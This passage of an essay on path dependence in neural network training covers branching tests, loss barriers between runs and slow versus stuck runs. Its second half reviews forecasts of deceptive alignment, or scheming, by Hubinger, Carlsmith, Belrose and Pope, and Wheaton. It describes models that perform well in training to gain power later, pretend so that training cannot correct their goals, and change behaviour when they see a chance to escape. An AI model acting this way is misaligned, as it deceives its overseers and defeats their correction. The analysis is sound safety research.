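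Whether the five models count as alike depends on the threshold. If copying one pair of heads works 94% of the time in one model and 96% in another, a 95% threshold puts them in different groups, though they may work in almost the same way. Circuit size is also a coarse description of a mechanism, since a network could spread the same procedure over two units or three. These results show that equally accurate networks can differ internally, but they don't show that the recurrent networks learned three different algorithms.

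### Testing when the outcome becomes fixed

Finished models can show that runs split, but not when. A branching test can, much like the replays with frozen bacteria.

1. Train one network, the parent, and save checkpoints along the way, including one before the first step.
2. From each checkpoint, start several children with the parent's weights but a new random order for the remaining data.
3. Train every child to the end, keeping the rest of the recipe the same.
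4. Sort the finished children by end state, at a grain chosen in advance, and count how many match the parent.

One then repeats this with other parents. Suppose two rules are equally common and training takes 10,000 steps. The table shows made-up results, averaged over many parents, for three ways the outcome could become fixed.

| Step at which the children branch off | Fixed at the start | Fixed around step 3,000 | Open until late |
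|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% match | 50% match | 50% match |
| 2,000 | 100% | 52% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 98% | 52% |
| 9,000 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the first case, the initial weights decide the rule and the order of the data makes no difference. In the second, the initial weights don't help predict the rule, but something between steps 2,000 and 4,000 settles it. Researchers could narrow that range by branching more often, then give several child runs the same batches over the narrowed range only. If those runs all learn the same rule, the batches explain the result. In the third case, even the network's state at step 9,000 is of little use for predicting the final rule.

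Real results may lie between these cases, so it helps to have a measure of how much a checkpoint decides. Let p be the share of all runs that end with rule A, and let q be the share of one checkpoint's children that do. The fraction decided by that step is

variance of q across parents / p(1 − p)

If p is 0.5 and every checkpoint has q = 0.5, the fraction is zero. If half the checkpoints have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1, the variance of q is 0.16 and the fraction is 64%. If every q is 0 or 1, the fraction is 100%. Small numbers of children inflate the estimated fraction. With ten children per checkpoint, chance alone would make it about 10% even if nothing had been decided.

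In the one-weight network with noise, a run's outcome is decided as the weight crosses the ridge. Half of the child runs that branch off at a weight of 0 reach +1, compared with more than 99% of those that branch off at 0.3, so almost nothing that happens after 0.3 helps explain why a run ended at +1.

Researchers can also test the effect of the initial weights alone by training several networks from the same initial weights with different data orders. Li and colleagues did this for each kind of parentheses network, using five sets of initial weights and three data orders, but they concentrate on depth and weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights), which had the largest effects. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models and found that initial weights and data order contributed equally to differences in performance.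 If the same is true of the rules that models learn, neither factor alone can explain which rules a model learns.

### Changing one weight

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues introduced a branching test for networks in 2020. They copied a partly trained image classifier, trained the two copies with different batches and different random changes to the pictures, and measured the barrier between the finished networks. They found a barrier when the copies separated early in training, but usually none when they separated after the first few epochs, so by then the valley was already fixed.

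This test changes the randomness of every later step, so it can't show how large a disturbance the network could have withstood. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the weights of one copy once and trained both copies on identical batches afterwards, so any difference between the finished networks came from that one change.

Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier between two finished image classifiers. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, had any effect. Wider, shallower networks and networks whose step size rose more slowly at first were more stable, but even combining these settings did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

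Near the ridge of the one-weight network, the effect of a small push grows by about 10% per step. Kwok and colleagues looked for this kind of exponential growth in the distance between their two copies and didn't find it, so the real process must be more complicated.

We may be able to infer very little about learned mechanisms from the barriers. In the two-weight network, averaging the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5, so a barrier of 0.5 separates two networks that behave identically.

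Kwok and colleagues had some evidence that their classifiers differed in more than this. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other didn't lower the barriers, and the copies' representations also differed more when the change came earlier. But a better way of matching the neurons might exist, and the networks reached similar accuracy. Finding out when a rule becomes fixed would require sorting the child networks by the rule each one learned, for instance by testing parentheses networks on strings such as ")(".

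Fine-tuning is usually less sensitive because the pretrained weights already contain useful structure, but more pretraining doesn't always reduce the sensitivity further. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from three stages of pretraining, and the models with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the language tasks.

### Slow runs and stuck runs

Two clusters of finished models may differ only because one learned more slowly. Saphra raises this worry about her own work with Juneja in The Gradient. If every model eventually left the worse cluster, the team would have discovered only that some runs take longer.

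Juneja and colleagues checked this by comparing their question models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the edge of the worse cluster moved towards the better one, but those near its centre moved further into it, so the difference between the clusters wasn't only one of training speed. This was a good check, but they ran it on the task where the two clusters behaved most alike, so it doesn't show that the 12 models misled by shared words were also stuck.

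It can also be hard to tell whether a run is stuck or has run out of time. In several of these studies, the step size shrinks towards zero during training, so every run nearly stops by the end, wherever it is. Continuing with larger steps would show whether runs leave the worse cluster. Even if they stayed, being stuck would depend on the training method. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths of almost constant loss connecting the clusters of sentence models, but training did not follow them.

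One split among the parentheses networks could well be a difference in speed. Some one-layer networks handled the new strings using only the first symbol. Others had the same score on those strings at one stage, then learned to compare the counts. The first group may have stopped at that stage. Li and colleagues suggest that their networks kept an early shortcut that no longer affected ordinary strings. With weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts, every one-layer network ended up comparing the counts.

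Differences in speed between runs can't account for most of the variation that Liao and Liang found. Every run continued for at least 6,000 steps after the model learned to look up the right item, and in the conditions where seeds disagreed most, more training didn't bring them closer together. Testing too early would still have been misleading, since in 32 of the 75 runs the preference between rare and repeated values reversed after the model learned the lookup. One model learned it around step 4,600, and its preference reversed around step 12,000 with no change in accuracy.

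These models may be drifting, rather than learning slowly or stuck. If two rules fit the data equally well, the loss does not necessarily keep a model at either one, so the model can drift between them until the step size becomes too small to move it further. Liao and Liang also found that doubling the length of training changed the results in some conditions, and that the data did not indicate beforehand which ones.

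A split between runs needs an explanation even if the runs differ only in speed. A developer who stops training at a fixed step gets the model as it is at that step. If that model hasn't yet learned the better rule, the fact that nearly every run eventually learns it doesn't explain why this one hasn't. The explanation has to include what made the run slow, or why training stopped when it did.

### How much of the path to include

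If runs from the same starting point end alike whatever happens later, the starting point is enough to explain the result. This is true of the fault detectors, and it may be true of some parentheses networks, if those with the same initial weights always learn the same rule. The initial weights are not enough to explain which valley a new image classifier ends in, since changing one initial weight can change the result even when the batches stay the same.

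An explanation of that classifier has to cover only a short stretch of its training in detail. After a few epochs, we can treat the checkpoint as a new starting point and leave out most of what follows, because different batches would usually have led to the same valley. We can therefore give a causal-sequence explanation of the first few epochs and an equilibrium explanation of the rest. For the question models near the edge of a cluster, the explanation probably has to cover a later stretch, since some of them were still switching clusters during fine-tuning. For Liao and Liang's model, the relevant stretch may be around step 12,000. Confirming this would require branching the run before and after that step, because the preference might have been about to change whatever batches came next.

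For many of the other models, the evidence supports only a probability. Of the 100 sentence models, 12 fell into the worse cluster, so the recipe probably produces such models between 6% and 20% of the time. A developer can use this range to predict the next run, and it helps explain why there were about a dozen such models rather than fifty. It doesn't explain why a particular model was one of them, regardless of one's view on whether low probabilities can explain outcomes.

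In some of these cases, the explanation may be missing only because nobody kept the records. If someone saved the seed and the code, and the hardware repeats its calculations exactly, they can rerun the training and branch from any step. Liao and Liang report that their runs repeat exactly. But if the branches continue to split until the last few hundred steps, the explanation will be a long list of batches that each moved the model slightly one way or the other, and even a complete list could contain no single event that decided the outcome.

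## Forecasting a trained model's goals from its end state or from its path

One can look for the events that decided a training run's outcome only after the run, so a forecaster has to rely on where such runs usually end or on the order in which things usually happen along the way. People have used both to forecast whether training will produce a model that behaves well only because good behaviour serves some other goal.

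In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) calls this deceptive alignment. A model is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" to mean nearly the same thing, performing well in training in order to gain power later.

Hubinger compares three people who all follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows the Bible to stay out of Hell. They represent internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models. Hubinger assumes that training is so varied and demanding that all three kinds of model perform perfectly. We then can't predict from the loss which kind will emerge, just as we couldn't predict from it whether a fault detector would rely on the light or the buzzer.

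### How much the path matters

Hubinger makes his case twice, once assuming low path dependence and once assuming high, because he was unsure how much the path matters. When path dependence is low, similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early in training, but when it is high, they can produce very different models.

In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but saw evidence for and against it. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently, which was evidence against it. In its favour, networks learning arithmetic eventually settled on an exact method after a long period of seemingly random behaviour, and Mingard and colleagues had found that gradient descent reaches particular solutions about as often as guess and check does.

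The evidence for low path dependence now looks weaker. Clock networks that give the same answer to every sum can still use different frequencies. When Pakman and colleagues sampled networks that fit the training pictures, trained networks did better on new pictures than the sampled ones in every comparison.

Carlsmith prefers not to rely on the term "path dependence", because it combines several questions. These include whether different initial weights or a slightly different recipe would change the result, and whether it matters that gradient descent has to build a model in small steps instead of jumping to the finished one. Every run might produce the same result, but a different one from what training would produce if it could skip the intermediate steps. Evolution, for example, seems to have great difficulty producing wheels. So even if runs with different seeds all produced the same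 result, we couldn't assume that comparing finished models would predict it.

### Comparing the finished models

If the path doesn't matter, we can ask which kind of model training favours by any route. Hubinger argues as follows:

1. Training favours the simplest model that fits the data, meaning the one whose weights take the least information to specify.
2. A model needs knowledge of the world, a way of planning, and a goal. All three kinds need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information the goal takes.
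3. An internally aligned model has to contain everything its developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one needs a reliable way of finding out. A deceptively aligned model needs only some simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because it can work out what its developers want as it goes along.
4. As developers ask for more complicated things, the goals of the aligned models become more complicated, but the deceptive model's goal doesn't. Eventually the deceptive model is the simplest.

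The usual way to make "favours" precise is to halve a model's probability for every extra bit of information needed to specify it. A model that is 10 bits simpler than another is then 1,024 times as likely. Hubinger doesn't know whether the gap is closer to 10 bits or 10,000.

He accepts that deceptive models are slower, since they have to work out that good behaviour now will serve their goal later, but he doubts that this will stop training from producing them. When researchers trained translation models of different sizes, the smallest ones that could fit the training data did worst on new data, which he takes as a sign that saving computation makes models generalize badly. This evidence is indirect because it compares small networks with large ones, not two equally large networks of which one spends some of its capacity on extra reasoning.

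Carlsmith also compares finished models but reaches the opposite conclusion. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer saves less than that, because it also has to understand what its developers want. It saves only the difference in the weights needed to connect one concept rather than another to its choices. Carlsmith guesses that a schemer's extra reasoning takes considerably more resources than this saves.

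In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) give another reason to expect the opposite. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape.

Assuming that all runs converge isn't enough to forecast a trained model's goals. An equilibrium explanation also has to identify what drives runs to the outcome, and people disagree about which pressures exist and how strong they are. Carlsmith's calculation suggests that simpler goals save little, but nobody has measured how much computation the extra reasoning takes.

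### Following the order of events

If the path does matter, we have to ask what a model learns first. Hubinger starts with a model that has learned proxies, which are goals that only correlate with good performance. For example, researchers trained an agent on game levels where a gold coin was always at the right edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin.

Training then improves both the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world, because improving only one brings diminishing returns. The model therefore learns that it is in training, and what its developers are training it to do, before its proxies are perfect. At that point, its goals don't lead it to use everything it has learned about how to perform well. Gradient descent could close this gap in three ways.

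Training could correct the model's proxies one mistake at a time, which would make the model internally aligned but take a long time. It could instead replace them with a goal of doing whatever the developers want, but the model would need a reliable way to identify what they want, and getting that right could also take many corrections. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which goes wrong if that is a person instead of its mother.

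Gradient descent could instead turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. A model that has a long-term goal of collecting coins, and understands training, will perform well now so that it can collect coins later. Hubinger thinks this is a much shorter route to the best possible performance. Once the model performs that well, its performance no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so he expects the goal to stay roughly the same.

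This is a forecast of the typical order of events, not a causal-sequence explanation, since the events haven't happened yet. It also relies on equilibria. Hubinger thinks each kind of model is stable once training reaches it, much as driving on the left is stable in one country and driving on the right is stable in another. If the proxies became perfect before the model understood training, becoming deceptive wouldn't improve its performance, and it would stay aligned. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely when the developers' objective is complicated, but more plausible when it is simple, such as predicting text.

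Carlsmith distinguishes two paths by which training could produce a schemer. In one, a long-term goal emerges for reasons unconnected with scheming, and the model starts to scheme once it understands its situation. In the other, which is closer to Hubinger's account, gradient descent creates the long-term goal because scheming improves performance. Carlsmith takes both seriously, but asks whether gradient descent could turn a model into a schemer in small steps, each of which would have to improve performance.

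Suppose a model that cares only about today's coins could escape its developers' control in 1,000 days. If training extended its concern to tomorrow, the model would still have no reason to perform well to get coins after escaping. Its performance wouldn't improve, so nothing would push its concern further into the future. Similarly, training barely changes an induction head until the previous-token head works. This problem would be smaller if a single step could extend the model's concern a long way. Early training has also probably moved the model's goals close to ones that would make it perform well without scheming, which makes it harder for scheming to develop this way.

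Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with an objection to Hubinger's last step. If the content of a schemer's goal makes no difference to its performance, nothing keeps that goal in place, and it might drift, as the preferences of Liao and Liang's models did when two rules fitted the data equally well. A model that expects its goal to change anyway has less reason to behave well to protect it. Deceptive alignment may therefore be less stable than Hubinger suggests.

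The table compares the two forecasts.

| | If only the finished models matter | If the path matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Deception is favoured, because it allows simpler goals | Deception is favoured, because it is the shortest route to the best performance |
| Carlsmith | Scheming is disfavoured, because the extra reasoning costs more than simpler goals save | Scheming is more likely, because a model may acquire a suitable goal early and get stuck with it |

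Carlsmith's forecast depends partly on whether one argues from the end state of training or from the path to it. He suspects that the path matters, and puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25%. This assumes that developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

Some later work combines the two forms. In the behavioural selection model published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, a pattern of thinking gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it. The forecast also depends on "implicit priors", which make some patterns more likely than others even if they lead to the same behaviour. But a comment on *Physics of RL*, which presents a toy model of training by reward, points out that some motivations may win because they improve performance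 sooner. If two motivations would eventually do equally well, the faster one may take over before the slower one has developed, and a comparison of their final performance would not show this.

### Counting goals

Much of the case for expecting scheming depends on the idea that a great many goals would lead a model to scheme. Carlsmith gives two versions of this counting argument. In the strict version, a model with almost any long-term goal could perform well by scheming, while a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to perform well. There are therefore more high-performing schemers than high-performing non-schemers, so other things being equal we should expect a schemer.

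The weakness Carlsmith sees in this argument is that training may favour one kind of model over a more numerous kind. Similarly, if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still go to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith relies more on a hazy version of the argument, in which the claim is only that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

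Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument would show that networks can't generalize. Suppose a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer every pair while getting all 992 examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

This number has about 430 million digits. Almost none of these ways gets even half of the other sums right, yet trained networks generalize.

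Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. It seems to work for dice only because people make them to land on each side equally often. If we apply it to every position in which a die could come to rest, we should expect dice to balance on a corner about as often as they lie flat, and if we apply it to "either it happens or it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. They think the hazy version has the same fault.

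In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger and others argued that simpler functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so we should count the settings instead.

Suppose a network has 100 bits of memory. A rule for addition takes 30 bits, and the other 70 can be anything, so 2^70 settings contain the rule. A table of the training sums takes 60 bits, and the other 40 determine the answers to all other sums. If each setting of those 40 bits gives different answers, there are 2^40 tables, or about a trillion, and only one rule. But each table takes up only one setting, so the rule takes up about a billion times as many settings as all the tables together.

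A count of settings therefore predicts that this network will generalize, and the parody doesn't refute it. But nobody has shown that such a count favours schemers in a real network. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that counting arguments aren't valid unless they are based on what networks are disposed to learn. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) still describes the basic argument as counting the possible outcomes of each kind and expecting the more numerous kind, unless there is a strong reason to expect the rarer one.

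Part of the dispute is about what "most" means. In their parody, Belrose and Pope count functions, while their critics count settings of the weights. But to forecast scheming, we need to know what share of starting points lead to a schemer. These quantities can differ greatly, as they did when we stretched one valley of the one-weight loss.

One participant asked what counting possibilities adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The participant also pointed out that the agent that learned to go right was easy to correct by placing the game's coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes, even though countless strange goals would have fitted those episodes too.

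The best reply is that this agent was far too simple to scheme. When the coin moved, the agent lost points by going right, so training could correct it. A capable schemer would go for the coin whatever its ultimate goal, so it wouldn't lose points for having the wrong one. The experiment is therefore good evidence about models that simply act on their goals, but weak evidence about models that could pretend.

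Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has an inner goal separate from its behaviour. They compare the idea of such a goal to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's complaint that natural selection can't distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at small black dots. In their view, neither selection nor training has to make this distinction, because it is enough to produce the right behaviour in every situation the animal or model is likely to meet.

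But the fault detectors behaved differently once the buzzer was disconnected, even though they had nothing like a separate inner goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* likewise points out that models that behave identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on their motivations. We can therefore ask how a model will behave in new situations without assuming that it stores its goal in one place.

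### What one run can show

Forecasts of deceptive alignment vary widely. Hubinger thinks training produces it by default, Carlsmith puts its probability at 25%, and Belrose and Pope put it at perhaps 0.1% or less. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton bases his forecast on four properties that he considers key to deceptive alignment, such as goal-directed behaviour. If deceptive alignment required all four, and each independently had a 30% chance of emerging, the chance of a model having them all would be only 0.8%. That chance would be higher if the properties tended to emerge together.

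Training a model repeatedly from different initial weights and comparing the resulting models' goals could narrow this range, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a frontier-scale model. Among the studies of repeated runs described earlier, the closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from much smaller models, those of Liao and Liang and the parentheses networks of Li and colleagues. In these models, the seed could affect which of two equally successful rules a model learned.

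These results support Hubinger's starting point that success in training doesn't always determine a model's later behaviour. But following such a rule is not the same as having a long-term goal, and these models had nothing to gain by pretending, so the results can't show how often training produces schemers.

A 25% forecast of scheming is ambiguous about repeated runs. If the path doesn't matter, it could mean a 25% chance that the recipe always produces a schemer and a 75% chance that it never does. If the path does matter, it could mean that one run in four produces a schemer. Suppose developers train one model and somehow establish that it isn't a schemer. In the first case, the next run won't produce one either, but in the second, the chance that it will is still 25%.

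Without an assumption about the path, one run shows very little about how often training produces a schemer. If the run produces one, we know the recipe can produce one, but the basin share of scheming could still be as low as 5%, since an outcome with that share would turn up one time in twenty. If the run doesn't produce a schemer, the share could still be as high as 95%. Eleven runs without a schemer would be good evidence against a share of 25%, but it would take about 3,000 such runs to show that the share was below 0.1%.

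The runs would also have to repeat whichever part of training determines the model's goals. Developers can fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model fairly cheaply, but the copies share whatever that model has already learned. *AI Goals Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario about AI development, suggests that a model's final goals may depend on which goals pretraining makes more likely. If so, a hundred fine-tuned copies might all have the same goals because of something that happened in their shared pretraining run, and a hundred copies from a second pretraining run might share a different set of goals.

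If developers keep checkpoints from a single run, they can see whether the model understood training before its behaviour became reliable, as Hubinger expects. A branching test could then show whether its later behaviour was already fixed at that point. But neither method would show how often other runs follow the same order.

Researchers would have to change the order to find out whether it matters. Ranadive and colleagues did something similar by varying the timing of a penalty on class-selective neurons, but they measured accuracy, not goals or misbehaviour.

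Hubinger's two arguments about goals imply different results for an experiment. Researchers could train twenty models to behave well first and teach them about AI training afterwards, then train another twenty on the same material in the opposite order. Deceptive models should be equally common in both groups if the path doesn't matter, but more common among the models that learned about training first if his argument about the path is right. Two deceptive models in one group and ten in the other would be hard to put down to chance. But counting them would require evidence beyond their behaviour in training, where Hubinger expects deceptive models to look the same as the other two kinds he considers.
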